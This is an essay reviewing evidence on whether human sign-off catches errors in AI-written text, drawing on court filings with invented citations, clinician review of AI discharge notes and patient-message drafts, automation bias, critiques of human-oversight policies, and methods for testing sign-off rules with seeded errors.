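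Canada's Federal Court requires parties to declare their use of AI in preparing a filing, but the court describes compliance as almost non-existent (Law360 Canada, *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*). Chief Justice Paul Crampton says that when someone at a conference asks who uses AI, more than half the room raise their hands (Law360 Canada, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*). A show of hands is a crude survey, and a lawyer may use AI without putting its text into a filing, but the gap is so wide that many people are probably ignoring the rule.

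A certificate works mainly as a reminder, so it should help people who don't know that AI invents cases. Litigants without lawyers are often in that position, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), but they also lack access to commercial legal databases. Under Florida's rule, they must therefore promise a check that some can't easily do. The certificate adds less for lawyers, whose signature already covers the citations.

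Courts could instead run the check themselves. Liu and colleagues built a test by inserting errors into 1,300 excerpts of legal briefs. GPT-5, which could search legal databases and the web, caught every invented case and 84 percent of the misrepresented ones. It caught only 18 percent of wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Clerks would still have to review whatever such a program flagged, but it would find most of the fakes whether or not anyone had signed a certificate.

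### The case for a signature

Even when a signer misses errors, the signature makes somebody answerable for the text. A language model can't pay a fine or lose a license. A Texas judge told a lawyer who blamed AI for bogus quotations, "I'm pinning my sanctions on your signature", according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney’s AI Mistakes* (2025). The signature also means the court doesn't have to work out which software went wrong. In 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the database doesn't identify the tool.

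Responsibility becomes less clear when several people share it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers had broken professional rules over fake citations but sanctioned only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. The leniency is understandable, but it weakens the deterrent against hasty approval.

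Accountability should also deter carelessness, if signers expect to be caught. Suppose courts caught one careless brief in 100, an invented figure, and always imposed the median sum of $3,000. The expected penalty would be $30 per careless brief, which a lawyer who charges $300 an hour bills in six minutes, less time than it takes to check 20 citations. Embarrassment, lost clients and the risk of suspension add to the deterrent, but a better chance of detection would probably deter more than another promise to check. Courts have also said that they would have imposed lesser sanctions on lawyers who were open about their mistakes, which gives signers a reason to correct an error quickly once they know about it.

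A signature can also give the reader a person to appeal to, but the two exemptions do this poorly. California's exemption waives the contact instructions along with the notice, and the EU's allows the responsible party to be a company. A rule meant to give readers someone to appeal to would require the reviewer's name on the message.

Finally, people may want a human involved for reasons unrelated to errors. Crampton argues that courts will keep the public's confidence if they can show they are being vigilant. Similarly, a patient may want to know that a doctor has thought about a worrying test result, even if the AI draft was already correct. That wish is reasonable, but a signature fulfills it only if the doctor has read the message.

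## What clinicians catch and miss when they approve AI drafts

Only a few studies, most of them small, have measured how many errors clinicians catch when they approve AI drafts of discharge notes and replies to patients' messages. In these studies, clinicians usually removed details that the model had invented, but they missed most errors that looked plausible. They also shortened the drafts and may sometimes have made them slightly less complete.

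### The comparison that measures sign-off

To find out what sign-off adds, researchers have to compare an AI draft before and after a clinician reviews it. Most studies instead compare AI-assisted text with text that a clinician wrote alone. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Discharge Instructions for Diabetic Kidney Disease*, for example, four senior specialists rated AI-assisted instructions and instructions written by residents. This comparison helps a hospital decide whether to use AI. But if the AI-assisted text gets better ratings, the model may account for the whole difference, and the reviewer may even have made the text worse.

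Other studies omit the step in which a clinician reviews the AI draft. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes one by Kaur and colleagues, in which health professionals rated ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. The AI replies scored higher for empathy and readability, with no significant difference in relevance or accuracy.

A much larger study at five London hospital sites also tested unreviewed drafts. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* that physicians checked 645 discharge summaries by GPT-4o mini and 649 by clinicians against the full patient records. The AI summaries were 22 percentage points more likely to be good enough to sign with minor edits or none. The physicians scored 26 percent of the AI summaries 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared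 with 45 percent of the clinicians' summaries.

Yesil concludes that hospitals still need strict human oversight to catch invented facts. That may be right, but the study didn't test oversight, because nobody measured what happened to a draft after a clinician had edited it. With a quarter of the drafts scoring 3 or more, reviewers would have plenty to find. It is less clear that they would find it, given that clinicians' own summaries had more of these problems. (People do sometimes spot in someone else's text an error that they would have made themselves.)

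### Discharge notes in Seoul

A Korean study made the comparison that the London one lacks. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested a drafting tool built on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, and trained on 592 cases from a Seoul hospital. Six emergency physicians wrote notes by hand for 50 other past cases. After an hour's break, they edited the tool's drafts for the same 50 cases. Three other emergency physicians rated the handwritten notes, the unedited drafts and the edited drafts from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which.

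| Average rating | Written by hand | Unedited AI draft | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

In the study by Song and colleagues, edited drafts scored higher than handwritten notes on all four measures, but unedited drafts scored higher still for completeness and correctness. Without the unedited drafts for comparison, human review would have looked like a success. Editing reduced the drafts' lead over handwritten notes by about a third in completeness and by more than a quarter in correctness. It clearly improved only conciseness.

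The losses are small and may not be real. The raters saw each draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, so they could have recognized it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first viewing, edited and unedited drafts differed significantly only in conciseness. The raters also agreed poorly about correctness, with an intraclass correlation of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. The safest conclusion is that the physicians shortened the drafts without making them more accurate on average.

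But average ratings can hide a rare, important correction. One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed this, and the least experienced left it in. Even if each of those five corrections had raised a note's correctness from 1 to 5, the average over 300 notes would have risen by just 0.07, the same size as the drop in ratings that editing appeared to cause. The patient's next doctor would probably care more about the false record of a splint than about a slightly less complete note.

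The tool also left something out of six drafts. Song and colleagues found that 21 of the 36 notes physicians had written by hand for those cases also omitted the item missing from the draft. They take this as a sign that the items were not critical to safety. It could also mean that the physicians were unlikely to catch the gaps, since someone who would leave a fact out of their own note is unlikely to notice that a draft lacks it. Song and colleagues checked whether editing removed the fabrication, but not whether it restored the omissions.

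The physicians had already worked through every case that day, which should have made errors easier to spot, but they had never treated these patients and had little reason to spend long on the drafts. They took a median of 32 seconds per draft, down from 69.5 seconds for a handwritten note. A person reading 238 words a minute reads about 127 words in 32 seconds, so the physicians had time to read a short note but hardly any to check it against the record.

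### Faulty replies to patients' messages

Biro and colleagues tested reviewers more directly in 2025 by giving them drafts with known errors. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area edited AI draft replies to 18 patient messages before sending them. Four of the drafts were faulty. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in a drug name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

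In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, each physician missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, only five dealt with the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four errors. Review helped by preventing about a third of the errors that would otherwise have gone out, but a clinic that relied on it would still send most of them to patients.

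Seven to nine of the physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft without editing it. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. An edit therefore shows that a clinician opened the draft, but it isn't good evidence that the clinician checked the facts.

The physicians' opinions were no better as a measure of safety. Fifteen of the 20 thought the drafts were safe to use, but 19 had sent at least one with an error, including at least 14 of those 15. Physicians, like readers of consent forms, can't report mistakes they haven't noticed.

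Some hospitals' own safety checks have the same weakness. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. They rated the errors in 356 of about 7,500 drafts. Such ratings can show what kinds of error physicians notice, but not how many errors they overlook.

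The experiment by Biro and colleagues has limits too. No real patient was waiting, and the physicians may have been less careful than at work, or more careful because they knew researchers would look at their edits. The experiment also had no group that answered the same messages without a draft, and some of the physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without one.

### Discharge documents for children

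*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial with real patients and families in a pediatric emergency department. The trial randomized 153 children into two groups. For one group, staff assembled discharge documents from templates as usual. For the other, an open-weight model running on the hospital's computers wrote drafts, which a clinician reviewed. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

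The randomized groups can't show what the clinicians contributed, because one group got both the model and the reviewer. But the researchers also tracked what happened to particular errors between the draft and the final document:

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition that nothing in the record supported | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded into the wrong words | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

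Abbreviations are easy to get wrong because many have several meanings. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. All three are ordinary medical terms, so a wrong expansion doesn't look like an error unless the reader thinks about the patient or checks the original note.

With 22 errors of each kind, both percentages are rough. The gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance if the errors were independent, but they may not have been. One confusing abbreviation could have appeared in several documents, or a few hurried clinicians could have let most of the errors through.

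The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. A hospital that tracked only edits would have concluded that they were reviewing carefully, and they were when it came to invented additions. The trial suggests that a single detection rate can be misleading, because a clinician might catch four errors in five or one in four depending on the kind of error the model tends to make.

The trial's raters judged that none of the errors left in the final records, in either group, had serious consequences. This is reassuring, although 58 records are too few to rule out a serious error in up to about 5 percent of AI-assisted ones. We also can't tell whether the clinicians had removed any serious errors, because that would require rating the unedited drafts.

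### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as closely as the task needs. Biro and colleagues think it contributed to their result. Most of the drafts in their study were fine, and they argue that "automation complacency increases with reliability", so the physicians may have stopped checking carefully. If so, a clinic that switches to a better model will have fewer errors in its drafts, but its reviewers may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

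This is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it, because every physician saw the same mix of good and bad drafts and none worked without drafts. Medical Economics lists other possible causes, including fatigue and a failure to think of another diagnosis once the draft has offered a believable one. The last is troubling because it means the draft itself could make a physician worse at diagnosis. A physician who starts from a draft about stomach bugs may only consider whether it sounds reasonable, rather than form an opinion about the child from the parent's message, as they would have to without the draft.

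Part of the explanation may simply be that some errors take much more work to find than others. An invented splint contradicts what the physician remembers or has just read. A wrongly expanded abbreviation can be found only by checking the source. Outdated vaccine advice is consistent with everything in the patient's record, so the reviewer needs to know the current guidance. To notice that a reply overlooks ketoacidosis, the physician has to redo the diagnosis, which is the kind of effort a draft is supposed to save.

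Omissions are especially hard to catch because a reviewer has to notice what is missing instead of correcting what is there, as O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *For the record*, a review of software that turns medical conversations into notes. They also warn that a fluent note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough draft, which at least reminds people to check.

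Omissions are also common. O'Kane and colleagues report that models invented 1.47 percent of the sentences in their notes and left out the content of 3.45 percent of the sentences in the conversation. Of the invented sentences, 44 percent could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 16.7 percent of the omissions. That is about 0.65 serious inventions per 100 sentences of the note and 0.58 serious omissions per 100 sentences of conversation. A conversation usually has more sentences than the note about it, so a typical visit probably produces more serious omissions than serious inventions.

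GPT-4 showed a similar pattern when it summarized 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) found that 47 percent of the summaries omitted something clinically relevant, 42 percent contained invented information and 10 percent contained an inaccuracy. Most of the errors were minor, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 on a seven-point scale. But inventions and inaccuracies were most common in the plan for the patient's care, where an error is most likely to affect what happens next.

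One remedy is to tell reviewers what to look for. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that dentists check every draft against a fixed list of items, such as which tooth the note refers to, doses, consent and possible omissions. A list should help with omissions in particular, because reviewers no longer have to think of the missing item on their own. But reviewers still have to use the list properly, and ethics boards have approved incomplete consent forms despite having a list of required elements.

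### Evidence that review helps

The most impressive result in favor of review predates language models. O'Kane and colleagues report that human review cut clinically significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. If clinicians did as well with AI drafts, California's exemption for messages they have reviewed would look much safer.

There are two reasons to doubt that they would. First, the figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), where professional transcriptionists helped correct the notes, so clinicians weren't responsible for the whole reduction. Second, a transcriptionist is paid to find errors, while a doctor reviewing a message usually wants to get to the next patient.

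The errors were different as well. Speech recognition errors often produce nonsense that any attentive reader would notice, but some produce plausible sentences. O'Kane and colleagues mention a program that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. A language model's errors are more often of this kind, in sentences that read well and make sense. Still, the study of dictated notes shows that human review can remove most serious errors under some conditions, which may include having trained people do the checking.

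The newer studies support the smaller claim that clinicians correct some errors when they review drafts. Physicians in Seoul removed the false splint from five notes out of six, clinicians in the pediatric trial deleted 18 of 22 unsupported additions, and even the physicians Biro and colleagues tested fixed about a third of the errors. Song and colleagues conclude that a brief review remains necessary. This seems right for fabricated facts, because a physician who knows the case can remove one in seconds.

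No trial seems to have shown that editing AI drafts prevented harm to patients. This is weak evidence against review, because serious harm from a single message or note is rare and a trial would need very many patients to detect a difference. The trial would also have to send some patients unreviewed drafts, which an ethics board might reasonably refuse to allow. Still, the main safety argument for sign-off is based on the corrections clinicians make to drafts, and the benefit to patients has to be inferred from them.

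### Use, length and time in practice

In ordinary practice, clinicians discard most of the drafts they get. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4 percent of the AI drafts. Better prompts raised the share from 12 to 20 percent. Eighty percent of all messages got no reply, possibly because none was needed, and the system wrote drafts for some of these too.

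Rejecting a draft is also a form of review, and probably an effective one. If clinicians discard the drafts that look wrong, the errors in those drafts never reach patients. But the logs record only which drafts clinicians used, not why. Clinicians may have rejected many drafts for being too long or for not sounding like them, and accepted others that were wrong but well written.

The time savings are modest. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that researchers at New York University found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, which reviewing and editing may offset. If a clinician uses one draft in five and saves 20 seconds on that reply, spending five seconds on each of the four rejected drafts cancels the saving, even without counting time spent checking facts.

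Other studies have also found that drafts save little time and need editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI replies from 2023 to 2025. In real use, clinicians adopted few drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. Measured time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden.

*AI Discharge Summaries Cut Physician Cognitive Fatigue* (Yesil, 2026) reports that prepared drafts saved barely three minutes per discharge summary but meaningfully reduced burnout. In a randomized trial, Lukac and colleagues compared two AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded visits, with doctors' usual methods. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) reports some improvement in measures of burnout, but both scribes continued to produce clinically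 significant inaccuracies. O´Kane and colleagues report that only one of the two saved time compared with usual care. They also found that studies with financial ties to a product reported time savings more consistently than independent studies.

These figures matter for safety because careful review takes time. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each scribe's draft. If a hospital buys the software to save three minutes per note, several more minutes of checking would cancel that saving. The software may still be worth having if it mainly makes work less tiring, but the hospital should then stop counting on it to save time.

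A July 2026 Dartmouth study of 146,000 messages between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians reached more pessimistic conclusions about AI replies to patients. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* explains that the researchers built a tool to measure how closely AI replies matched what physicians would write. The drafts often ran too long, failed to ask follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) concludes that such errors and extra details can mean more editing for physicians. Editing a draft can take longer than writing a reply from scratch, according to C4TBH's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*.

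Comparing a draft with a physician's real reply is a reasonable way to predict editing, but it assumes that the physician's reply is the right standard. A busy physician's two-line answer may leave out something the patient needed to know, and a longer draft that included it would then count as worse. The missing follow-up questions are harder to excuse, because trimming a draft can't add a question it should have asked, such as one about chest pain.

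Length is also where clinicians differ most from ethics boards. Boards and patient reviewers usually lengthened consent documents, while the physicians in Seoul mainly cut text. This may be because their incentives differ, since board members add sentences to forms that other people will have to explain, while physicians are responsible for their notes and want the next doctor to read them. The physicians also had less to add because the model had already written everything that might be needed.

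But clinicians don't always trim enough. O'Kane and colleagues reviewed several studies of AI scribes in which notes became longer while clinicians typed a smaller share of the text. Leaving text in is easier than deleting it, as with old boilerplate in consent forms.

### What patients understand

Kumar and colleagues had language models rewrite discharge summaries in plain language. Xi (2026) reports in *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries* that comprehension improved substantially and that patients, especially those with limited health literacy, felt they understood more.

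In the pediatric trial, however, AI drafts made no detectable difference to whether families' understanding, checked at follow-up, agreed with the medical record. The AI and template groups differed by −0.01 on this measure (95 percent confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10), so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

The results may differ because the studies had different starting points. Doctors write discharge summaries largely for other doctors, so a plain-language version could help a lot. The pediatric trial compared AI drafts with a hospital's existing templates, and emergency staff normally explain things to parents before they go home. Talking with staff also seemed to reduce the differences between consent forms.

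Neither study shows that a clinician's approval helped anyone understand. Kumar and colleagues tested the rewriting, and the pediatric trial tested the draft and the review together. To measure the effect of sign-off alone, researchers would have to give some patients the draft and others the reviewed version, then ask both groups the same questions. Song and colleagues had both versions of every note but asked only physicians to judge them, and recommend that future work test patients' comprehension.

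Approval might help patients by removing false statements, a benefit that comprehension scores don't capture. For example, a parent may fully understand a message that wrongly says their child has a stomach bug. Making such a message clearer without reviewing it better could do harm, because a clear and confident message gives the parent less reason to call back.

### How old the models are

Most of this evidence concerns models that are now well out of date. The table lists the model or date for each main study and whether its comparison can show what the reviewer contributed.

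| Study | Software | Comparison | Shows the effect of review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Speech recognition, published 2018 | Dictated notes before and after review | Yes, but transcriptionists did part of it |
| Kornblith | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, visits from 2012 to 2023 | Unreviewed drafts and patient records | No |
| New York audit logs | Drafts from October 2023 to August 2024 | Drafts used and not used | No |
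| Song and colleagues | Llama 3 8B (2024), further trained | Handwritten notes, drafts and edited drafts | Yes |
| London summaries, via Yesil | GPT-4o mini (2024) | Unreviewed drafts and clinicians' summaries | No |
| Biro, via Medical Economics | Generative AI, published 2025 | Faulty drafts before and after review | Yes |
| Pediatric trial, via Yesil | Open-weight model, reported October 2026 | Templates and reviewed drafts; drafts before and after review | Yes, for the errors it tracked |
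| Dartmouth | Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models, published July 2026 | Unreviewed drafts and physicians' real replies | No |

Error rates in drafts go out of date quickly. In the San Francisco study, 10 percent of GPT-3.5's summaries were error-free, compared with 33 percent of GPT-4's. Newer models are much better, so GPT-4's error rate is a poor estimate of the rate in a hospital's drafts today.

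What reviewers catch may change more slowly, because it depends on their attention and how much time they have. Better models won't make a missing diagnosis easier to notice, and they might make it harder if the remaining errors are mostly subtle and long runs of good drafts make clinicians less watchful. But this is a guess, because none of these studies compared what clinicians missed in drafts from an older and a newer model.

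Unnecessary editing also does more harm when the drafts are better. A small model from 2024 wrote notes that physicians in Seoul rated as more complete and more correct than their colleagues' own. For cases that involved a specialist, the raters found the unedited drafts more useful than the edited ones. A clinician who rewrites such a draft to suit personal taste may remove something useful, while the error that matters could be a single wrong word that looks normal. Clinicians would probably do more good by checking diagnoses, doses, abbreviations and possible omissions against the record and leaving most of the wording alone.

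## How far the comparison holds, and how to test a sign-off rule

With both consent forms and AI drafts, somebody approves the text before it reaches a reader who can't easily check it. The two kinds of review otherwise differ a lot, so the record of consent forms is a guide to AI drafts only where those differences don't matter.

| | Consent form | AI draft of a patient message |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A committee and its staff, sometimes at several hospitals | One clinician |
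| Time available | Weeks | Often less than a minute |
| Readers | Everyone considering the study | One patient |
| Reviewer's knowledge of the reader | General | Often the patient's own history |
| Usual result | Added or reworded text | Light edits, cuts or no change |
| If the reviewer objects | The researcher revises the form | The clinician writes a reply instead |

The number of readers determines which repairs are practical. If 500 people read a consent form, ten hours of interviews with test readers amount to 72 seconds per reader. A clinic couldn't spend ten hours testing a message that one patient will read once, but it could test the system that writes the messages, as the University of Arkansas did with its template.

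The board in Albala's department had the protocols on file and still approved consent forms that contradicted them. Clinicians who spend half a minute on a draft have a better excuse for missing errors, but more time would help only if they used it to compare the draft with the patient's record.

Clinicians also have some advantages over a committee. They often know the patient, and they can discard a bad draft, as they usually do. But a clinician with a full inbox gains from approving quickly, and nobody else reads the message before it goes out.

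Sign-off probably won't make individual messages longer, as board review did with consent forms. Boards add sentences, whereas clinicians mostly cut AI drafts or leave them alone. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so when a message is too long, the model is more likely the cause than the clinician. But the instructions a hospital gives its model could grow. After a complaint, someone could add "always mention side effects", and people would then be afraid to remove it, as they are with old boilerplate in consent forms. Every patient would get the extra sentence. This is speculation, but a hospital could check it by counting the words in its instructions once a year.

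The lesson that transfers best is that institutions keep evidence of approval but collect almost none about readers. A board can show when it approved a form, and a brokerage firm can show which principal approved a newsletter, but neither record shows whether anyone understood the text or acted on a mistake in it. Reviewers' confidence is no substitute for that evidence, as the experiment by Biro and colleagues showed.

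### Ben Green's critique and the replies

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found two flaws. People are unable to perform the oversight the policies call for, and the policies still make faulty algorithms look legitimate, which lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review both.

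One of Green's own experiments supports the first claim. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Green and Chen gave people files on defendants awaiting trial and asked them to decide each case, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. Working conditions can make matters worse. Green points out that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule", as quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

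This evidence applies only partly to AI drafts. A risk score predicts what a defendant will do, which an overseer cannot look up, whereas a clinician can look up a dose. Green's pessimism therefore seems too strong for errors that a reviewer can check against a record, though it may be right for a missed diagnosis. The second claim applies directly, because under California's exemption even a careless check removes the notice that AI wrote the message.

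Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, reply that accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. They list nine roles, including giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the people it affects, taking responsibility, slowing things down and preserving jobs. A signature could be worth requiring for one of these reasons even if signers caught few errors. But Crootof and colleagues also complain that policymakers rarely say which role they intend, so nobody can tell whether the person is succeeding. A legislature that wants somebody to be answerable should say so, and shouldn't also count the signature as a safety check.

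Their example of the corrective role is a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93 percent of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved, compared with 44 percent when a person had reviewed them. The two groups of cases may have differed, so review may not explain the whole gap. Review apparently prevented many false accusations, but a process that was wrong almost half the time would still have met a rule that merely required a human reviewer.

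In other replies, researchers accept that oversight often fails and ask what would make it work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A clinician approving a message clearly has causal power, because they can edit or discard the draft. Epistemic access, or knowing enough to judge, depends on whether they open the patient's record. Self-control suffers when they are tired and have 40 messages left. Clinicians usually have good intentions, but they also want to finish their inbox.

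Overseers who lack these conditions can end up taking the blame for somebody else's design. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The display showing which station was steering the ship used type so small that neither helmsman realized the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and went on buying a modified version of the same navigation system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns against scapegoating people for failures that are often outside their control. A hospital's decision to schedule 30 seconds per draft does much to determine how many errors its doctors will miss.

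Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. They acknowledge that overseers can introduce errors and that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. A signature is not evidence of effectiveness under that definition, so they are closer to Green than the disagreement suggests. The remaining dispute is over how often good design can make human review effective, and the replies offer little data on that. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on the subject is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks with proxy measures. Green may be too gloomy about what reviewers can do, but the demand that a rule's supporters supply the evidence is reasonable.

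### How many errors get through

The effect of sign-off on the number of errors depends on how good the drafts are as well as on the reviewer. If each faulty draft contains one error, then

Errors released = messages × error rate of drafts × (1 − detection rate)

The detection rate is the share of errors that reviewers correct before release. The table applies the formula to 10,000 messages, using assumed error rates of 5 and 1 percent. The detection rate of 80 percent is also assumed, while the rate of one third is roughly what the physicians achieved in the experiment by Biro and colleagues.

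| Error rate of drafts | Detection rate | Errors in drafts | Errors released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No review | 500 | 500 |
| 5% | One third | 500 | 333 |
| 5% | 80% | 500 | 100 |
| 1% | No review | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | One third | 100 | 67 |

Reviewed drafts from the worse system contain more than three times as many errors as unreviewed drafts from the better one. Reviewers would have to catch 80 percent of the worse system's errors to close the gap. The more dangerous clinic could therefore comply with a rule that requires sign-off but ignores the error rate of the drafts, while the safer clinic breaks it.

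The clinic with the better system could also review its drafts, and would then release only 67 errors. But preventing each error takes more review time as drafts improve. At 30 seconds per message, about the pace of the physicians in Seoul, reviewing 10,000 drafts takes 83 hours. That prevents 167 errors if 5 percent of drafts contain one, or one per half hour of review, but only 33 if 1 percent do, or one every two and a half hours.

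The formula also assumes that reviewers never add errors, although the local boards that Burman and colleagues studied did. In the last row of the table, review removes 33 errors from 10,000 messages. If clinicians added a new error to more than one message in 300, patients would get more errors with review than without it.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) found that people can make good AI output worse. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, some with the help of one of 13 language models, and experts graded the results on a seven-point scale. On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, people without AI averaged 3.5. The weakest models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 on their own, and people using them scored about 4.3. The strongest models scored 5 to 6 on their own, but people using them also scored about 4.3. A grade of 5 would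 have doubled their pay, so many would have earned more by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

These participants consulted a chatbot and then submitted their own work, rather than approving finished drafts, and some may never have got the model's best answer. The result is still a reason to measure what reviewers take away from a draft, especially now that models are better than the ones in the experiment.

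Counting errors also gives a typo the same weight as a fatal dose. Suppose five of the 100 errors in the better system's drafts could put a patient in the hospital. One clinic's reviewers catch four of those five and 29 of the rest, while another clinic's reviewers catch none of the five and 33 of the rest. Both clinics spend 83 hours on review, have a detection rate of 33 percent, and release 67 errors. The first spends about 21 hours for each dangerous error it stops, which most patients would consider worthwhile, while the second's review leaves its patients no safer from serious harm.

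Review is therefore most worthwhile when errors are rare but severe and a reviewer can recognize them. One example is a prescription for a drug to which the patient's record lists an allergy. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* observes that supervised drafting assumes experts will detect every critical error before the patient sees the text. That assumption might be nearly true for an allergy in the record, but the experiment by Biro and colleagues suggests it would be badly wrong for outdated medical advice.

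### Testing a sign-off rule

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has had training and that the system has a stop button. Or someone can run an experiment to find out whether overseers actually detect bad outputs. Langer and colleagues warn that checklists may miss the point of the law, while experiments need expertise and money and may not transfer from one setting to another. Review of consent forms has largely relied on checklists, so it seems worth working out what an experiment would involve.

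A test of a sign-off rule should measure an outcome for readers. For patient messages, a good one would be the share of patients who can correctly say what they should do next. Both unclear messages and clear ones that give the wrong advice would lower this share.

A clinic could randomly assign some AI drafts to be sent after sign-off and others to be sent directly, provided a mistake could do little harm, as with directions for a routine blood test. If reviewers caught a third of the errors, the error rate would fall from 5 to 3.3 percent, and the trial would need about 2,250 messages in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that fall. If only 1 percent of drafts had errors to begin with, it would need about 11,700 in each group.

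Nobody should randomize replies about chest pain this way, so researchers have to use simulations for risky messages. Gleason, Kidu and colleagues (2026) built a system for this at Johns Hopkins, described in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*. It lets a team test AI drafts on 6,941 real patient messages, outside the live medical records. Processing a message took about five seconds and cost at most about 4 cents. They tested whether the system ran, not how accurate the drafts were or what reviewers caught. Clinicians who tried it wanted more information about each patient. A simulation of sign-off would need to supply that information so that reviewers could check drafts against the patient's record.

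**The test should include seeded errors of several types**, because detection differs so much by type. A seeded error is a known mistake placed in a test draft so that researchers can count how many mistakes reviewers miss. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the plan for a study of AI-written discharge documents, has a usable list of seven categories, including factual errors, omissions, content that the source documents don't support, wording that is vague or too simple to be safe, and contradictions.

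Real failures make better test cases than invented ones. Patient Care Online (2026) describes one from the Dartmouth study of AI replies. A 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote about persistent nausea, and the AI draft suggested changing her diet. Her physician asked whether she might be pregnant. The draft's failure to raise pregnancy could serve as one of the omissions in the test.

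The number of seeded errors depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a detection rate *p* within a margin *e*, with 95 percent confidence, the usual formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *e*²

Nobody knows *p* in advance, so researchers use 0.5, which gives the largest *n*. For a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* = 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025 = 384.2, rounded up to 385 errors. Separate estimates for four error types would require 1,540 errors. The experiment by Biro and colleagues had 20 physicians and four faulty drafts, or 80 chances to catch an error, which gives a margin of about 10 points at best.

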